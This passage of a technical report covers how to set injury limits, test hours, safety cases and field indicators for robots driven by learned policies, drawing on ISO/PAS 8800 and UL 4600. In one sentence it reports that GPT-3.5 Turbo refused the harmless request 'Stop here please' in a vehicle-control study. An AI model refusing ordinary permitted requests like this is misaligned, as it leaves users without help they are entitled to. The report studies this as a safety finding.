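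The thresholds help define what counts as an event, but they don't limit how often contact can occur. A robot that stayed just below the limit could bump the same person 50 times a shift. Because the thresholds are based on healthy adult volunteers, they are also a poor guide for children or frail people, and they do not apply to a carton falling off a stack.

None of these baselines serves robots as well as crash statistics serve cars. A maker could combine them, using the contact thresholds to define an event, the worker and forklift rates as ceilings that the robot should stay far below, and MEM to help choose a target rate. One treated injury per million hours is a defensible starting point for discussion, though not an established norm. It is about a twenty-seventh of the American warehouse rate, but twice what MEM would allow for minor injuries in the example above.

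### A robot doing unpaid work at home

Suppose the same company sells a household robot that tidies toys, loads the dishwasher and carries hot food to the table. People do this work at home without pay, so no employer has counted the hours or recorded the cuts and burns. Researchers could make a rough estimate for some tasks, because time-use surveys record how long people spend cooking and hospitals record some burns, but they would find almost nothing to count for picking up toys.

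Such an estimate would also describe different people from those the robot puts at risk. Someone who burns a hand on a pan has usually chosen to pick it up. When a robot carries the pan, the person at risk may be a toddler who has not agreed to the risk and cannot read a warning. A positive risk balance for the household could therefore mean fewer burns for the parents but more for the child.

GAMAB is little more useful here, because the household machines people already accept are poor comparisons. Robot vacuum cleaners are light and stay on the floor, and washing machines keep their moving parts behind a locked door. MEM needs no comparable product, but the number of deaths it permits rises with sales. If a million homes with three residents each had a robot, the limit of one death per 100,000 people a year would permit 30 deaths a year. Each resident's risk would be low, but it is hard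 to imagine a regulator leaving the product on sale.

A home robot therefore needs a limit on the total number of serious injuries as well as a limit for each person. Setting limits by task also makes sense. Folding laundry can hardly hurt anyone, so a maker could release that function on modest evidence and wait for much more before letting the robot handle hot pans.

### From a limit to a number of test hours

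The validation target follows from the limit by a short calculation. ISO's emergency-braking example assumes that hazardous events follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. If injuries occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−λT)

To find the highest rate that is still compatible with an injury-free test, the tester sets this probability to 5% and solves for λ:

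λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

If the robots work for T hours without injuring anyone, the 95% upper bound on their injury rate is about 3/T per hour. Any higher rate would have produced at least one injury in more than 95% of such tests. Showing that the rate is no more than one injury per million hours therefore takes about three million injury-free hours, or 15 years of work for the warehouse fleet.

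If one injury occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/T, and the test has to run for about 4.7 million hours. A robot whose true rate is below the limit can easily fail the original three-million-hour test. At half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of finishing without an injury, and even at a tenth of the limit the chance is 74%. A company planning such a test therefore needs a robot much safer than the limit requires.

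The result depends on several assumptions:

- the injury rate stays constant during the test and afterwards
- one injury does not make another more or less likely
- the test hours resemble the hours of later use
- somebody notices and records every injury

A software update breaks the first assumption. Hours logged before retraining are evidence only about the old policy, so strictly the count returns to zero. A team could keep some of the hours if it showed that the update cannot affect the hazard, for instance because it changes only the menu on the robot's screen. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases, which is reasonable for measuring the effect its cars have had so far, but it uses a separate process to decide whether the next release is safe.

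Accidents may not be independent even without an update. If a supplier switches to shiny packaging that confuses the policy, all 50 robots encounter it in the same week, and several accidents may happen close together.

The third assumption is hard to justify for any product that moves between sites. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which deals with trained models that detect objects in laser-scanner data, reviews earlier studies of performance targets and finds that none examined whether a target met under one condition is also met under another. Three million hours in bright, dry warehouses would be weak evidence of safety in a wet loading yard at night.

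### Who is hurt, and how

Koopman and Widen object to using positive risk balance as the only criterion because an average can improve while some people become worse off. Of the 74 robotaxi incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported, 11 were in or near the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district with many emergency calls. Automated vehicles can also cause accidents that are hard to imagine with an attentive driver. In one case, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which hit her, stopped, lost track of her, and then pulled over with her underneath.

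Companies can respond by publishing separate figures for each group. Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with about 93 expected for human drivers, and nine that injured cyclists, compared with about 65. On this evidence, Waymo has not achieved its lower average by shifting risk onto people outside cars. But showing this took a great many miles of driving. In Teoh and colleagues' smaller data set, the rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than for human drivers. That figure came from three crashes, and the true rate could have been anywhere from about 60% lower than the human rate to almost four times as high.

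Robot fleets will have only small samples for much longer. If cleaners are in the warehouse for 5% of the robots' operating hours, three million injury-free hours include only 150,000 with cleaners present. The upper bound on the injury rate for those hours is 3/150,000, or 20 injuries per million hours. A fleet could therefore pass the overall test even though the upper bound for hours with cleaners present was 20 times higher than the overall bound.

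Another reply is that delay also causes deaths. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which releasing automated cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for much better ones. The argument is weaker in a warehouse. A robot that takes over heavy lifting might prevent five back injuries a year and cause one broken wrist. Total injuries fall, but the person with the broken wrist may be a visiting electrician who did none of the lifting. A fair comparison should also include a simple lifting aid, which could have prevented most of the back injuries.

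The two-part test in ISO 21448, which limits the risk in each known scenario as well as the average, answers much of the objection. It offers less protection against a new kind of accident, because nobody has described the scenario and the baseline contains no earlier cases. American vehicle regulators deal with such accidents after release. According to Koopman and Widen, they look for a pattern of losses that share a cause, and have not historically considered whether the vehicle is safer on average. A robot maker could adopt the same rule and suspend a task after the first serious injury of an unfamiliar kind, even if the fleet's injury rate was well below the limit.

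## Assuring the trained model itself under ISO/PAS 8800

A limit such as one treated injury per million hours applies to the whole robot, including its scanner, brakes and gripper. Developers need to know how good the trained model must be for the robot to stay within that limit, and what evidence would show that it is. ISO/PAS 8800 gives car makers a method for working this out, but the method is better suited to models that recognise things than to policies that choose actions.

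### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

The central concept is the AI output insufficiency, a shortfall in a trained component's output that is not caused by a fault. Jama Software (2025), a supplier of requirements-management tools, divides the causes into data problems, such as a poor collection strategy, and design problems, such as how developers optimised the model's parameters. The model that misses crouching workers may have a data problem, if its developers collected too few images of them, or a design problem, if they shrank the images so much that a crouching person looks like a carton.

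Developers derive safety requirements for the model, choose a model type and protective measures, build datasets, train the model, and test it both alone and inside the vehicle. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the sources of these requirements, including the safety requirements passed down from the vehicle, the range of possible inputs, and insufficiencies found in operation, so a problem in the field can restart the process.

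ISO/PAS 8800 contains more binding requirements than ISO 21448, and *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) sets out many of them. Developers must search each dataset for gaps that could make the model unsafe, and trace every data requirement to a safety requirement. Every test of an AI component must have a pass mark. Protective measures in ISO's 2024 draft include redundant components and ways to handle inputs unlike the training data.

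All this evidence goes into an assurance argument, which links each claim about the model to the results that support it. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes this as work that continues throughout the system's life cycle. After release, the company collects field data, evaluates the risk, and validates and approves the model again after any retraining.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) has considerable limits. It leaves hazard and risk analysis to other vehicle safety standards. It also gives no detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because applications differ widely and the technology changes quickly. Its section on deriving requirements for a particular kind of AI deals with supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples paired with correct answers.

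*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the assumption that someone has already converted the vehicle's acceptance criterion into error rates for the AI component. It argues that this has not been done for cars that drive themselves but can hand control back to a driver. Robot makers are further from having such error rates because they often lack an agreed criterion to convert.

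ISO marked the specification for revision on 10 February 2026. In March it abandoned a plan for another specification in two parts, including *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*. On 7 October it instead registered two parts of a full international standard: *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, for definitions, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, for general requirements. Later parts may cover particular AI methods, possibly including learned policies, but the scope is still road vehicles. Two companion reports from DIN have been in preparation since June: *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

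### From missed stop signs to training images

Hawkins applies the method to a model that finds road signs in a self-driving vehicle's camera images. The vehicle's engineers first decide how many stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. Suppose they allow one miss in 100,000 miles, and the vehicle passes 100 stop signs every 1,000 miles. It may then miss at most one stop sign in 10,000.

The model itself can make far more errors, because the camera takes many images of each sign and other software combines the results. The engineers also work out how early the vehicle must detect a sign to stop comfortably on a bad road. In Hawkins's example, this analysis produces three safety requirements for the model:

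- It detects a stop sign on the vehicle's path in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it.
- It correctly reports no stop sign in more than 99% of the images without one.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Developers need a quantity they can measure during training, so Hawkins converts the three requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score, from 0 to 1, combines missed signs, false detections and how closely the model's box fits the sign. The model must reach it across stated levels of rain, fog, glare and ambient light, and with partly hidden or damaged signs. Two models with the same score can miss different numbers of signs, so developers must show that a score of 0.90 is enough to meet all three requirements.

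The data requirements follow from these conditions. The images must resemble those from the vehicle's own camera and contain only signs used in the UK, in equal numbers for each type. Each box must enclose the whole sign, even if a branch hides part of it, and the data must include every viable combination of conditions. In the example, the developers start with about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign from German roads. They remove signs that the UK does not use, merge rare wildlife warnings, and add synthetic images of heavy rain.

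Covering the combinations of conditions is hard even for road signs. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, and the other three conditions have three each, which makes 1,728 combinations. With 43 types of sign, there are more than 74,000 cases, so the dataset could not provide even one image for each. Many combinations are not viable, but someone still has to justify leaving them out.

For the final evidence, people who did not develop the model assemble a separate set of images, including extremes and difficult combinations such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. Because the haze is edited into the images, the developers must relate that level to real visibility before they can claim that the model copes with fog as well as a competent driver. If the model copes less well, Hawkins suggests limiting the vehicle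 to lighter fog. ISO/PAS 8800 supports this limit by requiring developers to report when a model meets its requirements for only some of its inputs.

If a model detected 19 of 20 stop signs in every image where they appeared and missed the twentieth every time, it would meet the 95% requirement, but the vehicle would drive past one stop sign in 20. Errors in successive images of the same sign tend to occur together, so an average over images is a poor measure of the chance of missing the sign altogether.

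### SMIRK, an earlier safety case

A Swedish research project had already set a target for sequences of images. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the trained component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system for rural roads. SMIRK ran only in a simulator, and the researchers wrote that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. The work predates ISO/PAS 8800 and is now of interest mainly for its method.

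The researchers used the SOTIF process to find the hazards of the whole system, which were missing a pedestrian and braking when there is no pedestrian to avoid ("ghost braking"). For the model, they followed AMLAS, a University of York method whose first author is Hawkins. Its six stages cover scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and produce 34 pieces of documentation and evidence.

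In SMIRK, a radar detects an object and the camera model decides whether it is a pedestrian. The targets applied when the radar estimated less than four seconds to a collision:

| Quantity | Target |
|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 metres | 93% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | At most 7% |
| False detections per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% |
| Sequences of five images with no more than one miss | 99% |
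| Error in a pedestrian's position | At most 50 cm |
| Processing speed | At least 10 images per second |

The target for sequences is stricter than it looks. If misses were independent, a model that missed a pedestrian in 7% of images would miss two or more images in about 4% of sequences, four times the permitted share. To pass, it could miss only about 3% of images, or fewer if its misses came in clusters.

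Borg and colleagues adapted these targets from an earlier system for detecting people at crossings, and took the 93% from a worked example in AMLAS. They did not derive the targets from an acceptable number of injuries, a step whose absence *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* criticises. They also found that simulated images were particularly weak as examples of non-pedestrians. A simulator contains only the objects someone has modelled, whereas a real road has many other things that a model might mistake for a person.

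SMIRK also had a "safety cage" that rejected images unlike the training data. Even this very restricted system needed a large safety case. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for concentrating on development. The monitoring requirements in ISO/PAS 8800 partly address this problem.

### The same steps for the warehouse robot

The earlier example allowed the warehouse robot one dangerous arm movement per 20,000 hours. If the robot moves a carton every 30 seconds, that is one dangerous movement per 2.4 million cartons. The table applies Hawkins's steps to both machines and does not yet account for the robot's safety scanner.

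| Step | Stop-sign model | Warehouse robot's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for the machine | Missed signs per 1,000 miles | One dangerous arm movement per 20,000 hours |
| Requirement for the model | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 | One dangerous movement per 2.4 million cartons |
| Conditions | Weather, light, hidden or damaged signs | People's posture and position, type of carton, camera angle, light |
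| Data | Images with boxes drawn around the signs | Recorded demonstrations, including some with people nearby |
| Evidence | A separate set of images | Trials of the complete robot |

Setting a requirement for each output works for the stop-sign model but makes little sense for the policy. A policy that issues ten commands a second issues 720 million in 20,000 hours. One bad command usually does no harm, because the next can correct it a tenth of a second later. The danger comes from a run of commands that together drive the arm into someone, so the requirement has to cover the whole movement.

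**Several actions can be correct.** A stop sign has one correct location, but a robot arm can safely pass a worker on either side. If half the demonstrations go left and half go right, a model trained to stay close to the average may steer straight at the worker. Many newer policies avoid this by committing to one path, but testers can still misjudge them by scoring their distance from a demonstration. A safe detour on the other side scores poorly, while a movement only 3 cm from the demonstrated path may score well and still trap a finger. Limits on speed, contact and distance from people, like those Huang and colleagues proposed, make better requirements than closeness to a demonstration.

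**Demonstrations do not show whether an action was safe.** A second person can check whether a box encloses a stop sign, but a demonstration shows only how an operator moved a carton. The operator may have reached over a colleague's head and avoided an accident by luck. Reviewers would have to mark such moments in the recordings before training. The training data would also need examples of the robot recovering from problems, which a skilled operator rarely provides. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an unchanged adoption of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, notes that safety rules during data collection also limit what a model can learn about unsafe situations. Developers cannot swing a robot arm at a crouching worker to record the result, so they need dummies or simulation.

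Because each movement changes the policy's next input, developers can use stored test images to check the policy's first command in a situation but not where the arm ends up. To check that, they need trials in which the policy controls a real or simulated robot from start to finish.

**The robot maker may not know the pre-training data.** Hawkins's developers also start from an existing model, which recognised objects for an autonomous truck. They can justify this because the truck and the new vehicle encounter similar scenes. A maker that buys a vision-language-action model (VLA) may know only that its supplier trained it on a huge collection of images, text and robot recordings. The maker cannot search that collection for gaps or confirm that its own test scenes were not in it. It can apply the full dataset process only to the data it adds for the warehouse.

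For legged robots, there may be no recorded dataset to check, because developers often train the policy by trial and error in simulation, rewarding it for walking well. The nearest equivalents are the reward and the simulator's settings, such as the range of floor friction. If the reward favours speed and staying upright but doesn't account for people, the robot could learn to recover from a stumble by stepping onto someone's foot.

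### Where a VLA fits in ISO/IEC TR 5469

How much of this work a robot maker must do depends on the job it gives the model. ISO/IEC TR 5469 offers a classification that is not tied to cars. One scale describes how the AI is used:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside a safety-related system and can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Works inside such a system, for example on diagnostics, but cannot make its decisions |
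| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers develop the system but does not run in it |
| C | Lies outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Lies outside the safety function and cannot affect it |

The other scale describes how far existing methods can assure the technology. Engineers can assure Class I with existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods were known for Class III when the report appeared in 2024. One product can span several classes. For example, the ordinary software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I while the network itself is Class II or III.

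At level D, existing methods are enough whatever the class, so a robot maker has a strong reason to aim for it. But level C is a better fit for a VLA that moves the arm, even if a conventional scanner protects people. The report gives AI that changes how often a safety system has to act as an example of level C, and a policy that often swings the arm towards people makes the scanner intervene more often.

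The level rises if the robot's safety depends on the model. If the VLA decides whether an object is a person and whether to stop, the level is A1. The level is arguably also A1 when the VLA stacks heavy cartons beside a walkway and no other safeguard would prevent a collapse, even if the maker never called stacking a safety function. A frozen policy for a few warehouse tasks could be Class II, because its maker can test those tasks thoroughly. A VLA that accepts any instruction looks more like Class III.

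ISO/PAS 8800 does not use these classes, but ISO relates the document's guidance to levels A1, A2 and C. A maker that can justify level D therefore has little need for that guidance.

The intended successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, matters because the new edition of IEC 61508 will refer readers to other documents for most guidance on AI. In May 2024, ISO/IEC registered a project for *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which is to contain application examples. The project was still at that stage in January 2025.

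### Can a general-purpose model meet these demands?

In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover doubt that car makers can currently assure general-purpose language models for vehicle control. They point out that an AI company develops such a model for many purposes, while the car maker has to show that it is safe for one without controlling the original data or the training. Additional training can also have unintended effects, even when the new data looks harmless. A robot maker that fine-tunes a VLA on carton handling therefore cannot assume that the model's other behaviour stays the same.

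Feakins and colleagues also find little help in ISO/PAS 8800 on value alignment, which it defines as behaviour in line with human values and the expected human intent. The suggested measures include adversarial testing and specifying values. For a purchased model, specifying values often means writing plain-text instructions, which the model may not follow.

The experiment used Talk2Drive, open-source software that turns spoken requests into vehicle commands, and tested 30 requests with each of four language models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest, refused the request "Stop here please", while the other three complied. The average time from speech to command was 1.8 seconds for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 3.1 for GPT-5.2 and 3.7 for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Flash Preview once took 105 seconds.

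At 1.5 m/s, the warehouse robot would travel 2.7 metres in 1.8 seconds and 5.5 metres in 3.7 seconds. A spoken "stop" that passes through such a model cannot replace an emergency stop button. The delays are less relevant to VLAs, many of which run on the robot and produce several movements a second. Thirty requests are also too few to estimate how often a model refuses, as the researchers acknowledge. Their argument about unknown training data applies much more directly to VLAs.

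There is more reason for optimism about narrower tasks. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a model that estimates a battery's remaining charge. The model outputs a single number, which engineers can compare with measurements. Limiting the warehouse robot to ten tasks chosen from a screen would bring it somewhat closer to this case.

The maker can also limit the model's outputs. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor that uses formal rules to keep an AI component's output within a safe range, whatever happens inside the model, and records each violation so that developers can improve the model or the rules. On the warehouse robot, such a monitor could cap the arm's speed, keep the arm out of the aisle and prevent high lifts near people.

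These limits reduce what the maker has to prove about the model. Without any other safeguard, the policy could make at most one dangerous arm movement per 20,000 hours, and showing this with 95% confidence would take 60,000 hours without a dangerous movement. If an independent safeguard stopped 19 out of 20 such movements, the policy could make at most one per 1,000 hours. The test would then take 3,000 hours, or 60 for each of the 50 robots. The maker would also need evidence of the safeguard's success rate, and the robots would have to record the dangerous movements it stopped.

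For moving closed cartons, this approach makes the requirements of ISO/PAS 8800 seem achievable even if the pre-training data is unknown, because the maker can test the finished policy on nearly everything it will be asked to do. The approach fails when the robot accepts any request or picks up any object, because no finite set of trials can represent its work. The monitor also does not account for a box cutter, and neither does the conventional safety controller.

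## Safety cases and field indicators for robot fleets

Even with trial results for the policy, a certificate for the safety scanner and an agreed limit on injuries, the warehouse robot's maker still has to explain why these mean that people can safely work beside the robot. A safety case sets out that explanation so that an outsider can check it. Once the robots are in use, data from the fleet can show where the explanation was wrong.

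### Claims, arguments and evidence

In *We Deliver the Promise of Autonomy*, a presentation to mining-safety specialists, Fratrik and Nneji (2020) reduce a safety case to three questions. The claims answer "What does safe mean?", the arguments answer "Why do we think it's safe?" and the evidence answers "Where's the data?" In an example for driverless machines from Tiusanen and colleagues, the claim is that the machine will not hit pedestrians. The argument is that it can detect and avoid them, including people who appear from behind obstacles. The evidence comes from analyses, calculations, simulations and tests.

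A full safety case is a tree of claims. Engineers split the top claim into smaller ones until evidence can directly support each one. Many draw the tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols for such arguments. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger et al., 2024) describes how the argument can fail. The evidence may be weak, as when a maker tests the scanner only in an empty hall. The smaller claims may not be enough to establish the larger one, for example if they cover the arm and the base but not falling loads. Or an assumption may stop being true, as when a school class visits a warehouse that was supposed to admit only adult staff.

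Safety cases are also used outside the car industry. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), in *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, note that the Norwegian certification company DNV asks for claims and evidence in its guidance on AI-enabled systems. The claims depend on the machine. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) reports discussions among groups of specialists about robots for several industries. The rail group wanted the safety case to show that a robot would not stray into operational areas. The nuclear group wanted an explanation of how the robot handles failures without human help, and the underwater group wanted evidence that performance does not degrade over many repetitions.

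### What UL 4600 requires

The third edition of UL 4600 is 291 pages long. According to Ratiu and colleagues, chapters 5 to 17 set out what the safety case should contain, in numbered clauses with more detailed prompts. Each prompt is labelled mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended or pitfall. Fratrik and Nneji compare the prompts to a hazard list used to check repeatedly for anything overlooked.

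Developers can exclude a listed condition from the operational design domain (ODD), but they then have to argue that the exclusion is safe. UL (2023) gives the example of a vehicle whose ODD excludes snow. Unforecast snow may still fall during a journey, so the developers argue that the vehicle can stop in its lane, and show that this will happen too rarely at that location to create an unacceptable risk. If the warehouse robot's ODD excludes wet floors, its maker likewise has to consider a leaking roof. The maker would need evidence that the robot can stop on a wet floor without dropping its load, and a rough estimate of how often the roof leaks.

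According to UL Standards & Engagement, conformance to UL 4600 involves both self-assessment and independent assessment. The standard has no pass mark, so the maker has to set its own acceptance criterion. UL says its requirements are necessary but may not be sufficient for a complete safety case. An assessor could therefore find that a robot maker has addressed every topic, and a regulator might still consider the maker's injury limit too high.

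### Which parts assume a vehicle

The first edition of UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) used light road vehicles as its worked example. UL expected many of the prompts to apply to other machines but did not separate them from those specific to road vehicles, so a robot maker using that edition had to sort the prompts one by one.

The mining presentation gives an idea of which parts of UL 4600 would apply to robots. Fratrik and Nneji worked for Edge Case Research, which helped UL develop the standard. Much of their outline applies unchanged to a mine truck or a warehouse robot: engineering processes, maintenance, incidents, data networks, cloud computing and feedback from the field. Other parts assume a public road, such as a heading for road users that lists pedestrians, light mobility and emergency responders. The slides mention plans for companion standards on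 heavy trucks and drones, but none for mining, and the supporters they name are car, insurance and freight companies.

UL 4600's exclusions matter more for a robot arm than for a car. The standard leaves out mechanical aspects such as sharp edges and pinch points, because other standards cover them. A pinch point on a car might be an electric window, but on the warehouse robot it is the gripper, and a learned policy controls when it closes. UL 4600 also leaves out the specific intended function, such as cleaning a surface or delivering fragile cargo. The maker can cite ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, for the arm's conventional safeguards, but would still have to write its own prompts for what the policy grips, where it puts the object and when it lets go.

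UL 4600 also excludes any risk reduction that depends on a human driver, supervisor or remote operator. It covers whether a machine responds properly to remote commands, but not whether remote operation is safe overall. A robot that calls a remote operator when it gets stuck therefore needs a further argument about how much the operator can see and how quickly they can react.

### Safety performance indicators

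UL 4600 requires companies to keep testing the safety case after release with safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI is a metric, supported by evidence, with a threshold that tests a particular claim in the safety case. A breach counts against the claim, but a claim can be false even while its indicator stays below the threshold.

The number of cartons a robot moves per hour is an ordinary performance metric, since no safety claim depends on it. UL treats a car's ride quality and fuel economy likewise. Even the number of emergency stops is a safety performance indicator (SPI) only once someone has specified which claim it tests and how many stops would be too many. Aviation uses the term more loosely. The International Civil Aviation Organization applies it to a data-based parameter and has a separate term for the target, and the Flight Safety Foundation found that companies define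 and use such indicators in very different ways.

A lagging indicator counts incidents that have already happened, such as injuries. A leading indicator gives warning before a serious loss, for example by counting unexpected activations of a fail-safe. According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone and highly recommends comparing the two kinds. For example, if the leading indicators predicted one injury a year and four people were hurt in a year, the prediction needs correcting.

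UL 4600 also requires companies to record which version of the product each measurement came from. This is essential for a learned policy because if the maker installs a retrained policy halfway through the month, the monthly average could hide a drop in performance after the change.

### An argument for the indicators themselves

UL 4600 gives many examples of safety performance indicators (SPIs) but often doesn't explain why they would keep a product safe. Ratiu and colleagues, from Volkswagen companies and two German universities, wrote out that argument. Three branches support their top claim, which is that the indicators keep the safety case valid throughout the product's life.

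The first branch covers choosing indicators. The company must have enough lagging indicators to record every incident and near miss at system level, and enough leading indicators to give it time to react. The second branch covers collecting and analysing breaches. The time available for this depends on the size of the fleet. If 50 robots each meet a dangerous condition twice a day, they will meet it 700 more times during a week's investigation. The third branch covers the response. The company can revise the safety case, change the software or training data, or restrict operation by reducing speed, closing off areas or, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet.

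Ratiu and colleagues then looked for ways their own argument could fail. They list 11 challenges, including that no set of indicators can cover an open world and that a response may come too late. To detect such failures, they propose "meta-SPIs", which monitor the indicators. One detects a loss that no lower-level indicator predicted. Another detects a second breach of an indicator before anyone has finished analysing the first, which suggests that the safety team can't keep up. A third detects a response that fails to prevent further breaches. These proposals are still untested, and Ratiu and colleagues call the work an initial step.

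### Part of a safety case for the warehouse robot

The top claim could be that the robot, moving closed cartons of up to 8 kg in this warehouse, causes at most one treated injury per million operating hours. The table shows three of the smaller claims, with illustrative numbers.

| Claim | SPI and threshold | Data source | Action on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot detects a hand near the gripper before closing it | At most 0.01 missed hands per 1,000 picks, checked monthly | A second camera above the pallet, with a person checking each clip it flags | Stop people and robots from stacking together until a new policy passes its tests |
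| The policy rarely moves the arm towards a person | At most one scanner stop for this reason per 2,000 hours, checked monthly | The safety controller's log, matched with the arm's recorded path | Slow the arm and return to the previous policy |
| Stacks stay up after the robot leaves | At most one toppled stack per 300,000 pallets, checked over a rolling year | Photographs by passing robots, and staff reports | Reduce the stack height and inspect existing stacks |

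The thresholds come from the top claim. If one dangerous event in 50 injures someone, as assumed earlier, the fleet can have up to ten dangerous events a year, and this allowance has to be divided among the three claims.

At 120 picks an hour, the fleet makes 24 million picks a year. The first threshold allows 240 missed hands a year. If a separate limit on gripping force prevents harm in 99 of 100 cases, about 2.4 of these are dangerous. The second threshold allows 100 stops a year. If the scanner catches 19 of 20 such movements, it misses about five. With 40 cartons to a pallet, the third threshold allows two toppled stacks a year. The total is just under ten, which leaves almost nothing for hazards outside the table, such as the moving base, so a real case would need stricter thresholds.

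The first indicator should quickly show whether the miss rate is too high. The fleet makes two million picks a month, so the threshold is 20 missed hands a month. A policy with half the permitted miss rate would exceed 20 in only about one month in 600, while a policy with twice the permitted rate would exceed it almost every month. The third indicator is much slower, because it takes three toppled stacks within a year to breach the threshold. The maker could add a leading indicator, such as the share of stacks that lean by more than two degrees.

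The second camera may have the same weakness as the first. If neither recognises a hand in a brown glove against cardboard, the count stays at zero even though the claim is false. Staff could check this by placing a dummy hand near the gripper a known number of times, in different gloves, and recording how many of the first camera's misses the second camera catches.

The first two claims also have protection that does not depend on the policy, namely the force limit and the scanner. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes a simple measure of how common this is:

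coverage = critical hazards with a barrier independent of the policy / all critical hazards

Suppose the warehouse robot has five critical hazards: the base hits someone, the arm hits someone, the gripper closes on a hand, a stack topples, and the robot picks up a box cutter. Only the first three have an independent barrier, so coverage is 3/5, or 60%. Coverage is a poor overall score because a scanner with a large blind spot counts the same as one without. It is more useful for identifying the hazards that depend entirely on the policy, which most need good indicators.

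The safety case holds only for the configuration the maker tested. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) ties a safety claim to the specific gripper, sensors, workspace and types of object. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* adds that a new camera, firmware version, floor layout or policy can invalidate the evidence for a hazard and reopen that hazard. An integrator that fits a wider gripper would therefore need to revisit at least the first claim, even if the policy stays the same.

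### Incidents that nobody counts

The United States has a federal duty to report robotaxi crashes but no general equivalent for warehouse robots. Employers must report deaths, amputations and hospital admissions, whether or not a robot was involved, but they do not have to report near misses.

The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* describes a 2019 case in which a robot arm struck an employee who had entered a machine to troubleshoot a laser. The only source for the case is a record from the workplace safety regulator. Even a complete set of such records would lack the operating hours needed to calculate an injury rate.

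Much of the public information about newer robots comes from the news. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) lists a humanoid that collided with and injured an elderly spectator in Chengdu. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) lists an injury during a test. Both incidents attracted press coverage, but a warehouse worker's bruised arm is unlikely to. According to Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid safety risks draw scrutiny as robots get heavier*, humanoid makers told the Wall Street Journal in 2026 that they knew of no deaths or serious injuries caused by humanoids. This is mildly reassuring, but the makers know only what their customers tell them.

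Most contacts between robots and people should be minor, and workers have little reason to report a nudge that doesn't hurt. If they report one contact in 20, an indicator based on their reports will be 20 times too low. The indicator can also fall because workers report fewer contacts, for example if a supervisor complains whenever a report stops the line. The robot's force sensors are a better source, although someone has to separate contacts with people from contacts with cartons. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* recommends logging unusual contacts, near misses and "unsafe successes", in which the robot completes the task but breaks a safety constraint.

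Makers of legged robots also have to define what a near-fall is before they can count near-falls. IEEE (2025) identifies stability as the area where humanoids most urgently need performance metrics and safety validation.

Site owners can also withhold data. A car maker can collect data from its connected vehicles on public roads, but a warehouse robot's camera records the site owner's employees, stock and working methods. Owners of sites with many incidents have the most reason to refuse to share the images. One compromise is to calculate the indicators on site and send the maker only the counts and operating hours. The maker would then know that the robot had failed to detect a hand 30 times, but not why.

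Some indicators need no images. NVIDIA describes a safety system for driverless forklifts that uses cameras mounted around the warehouse. When a light fails or steam obscures the view, the system stops relying on these cameras and reactivates the forklift's own safety functions. The number of such events per 1,000 hours would be a useful leading indicator and would reveal little about the customer's business.

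Injuries themselves are usually too rare to breach a threshold soon. If the warehouse robot were ten times as dangerous as the top claim allows, the fleet would injure two people a year on average but would still have a 61% chance of injuring nobody in its first three months. A fleet that exactly meets the limit has an 18% chance of at least one injury in its first year. The maker should investigate that injury, but a single case does not show that the rate is too high.

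A graded measure of confidence may suit such claims better than a single threshold. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes a way to update confidence while the system is in use. Subjective logic represents uncertainty separately from belief and disbelief, so a first month without incidents could leave a claim about injuries largely uncertain instead of appearing to confirm it.

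### What robot makers have published

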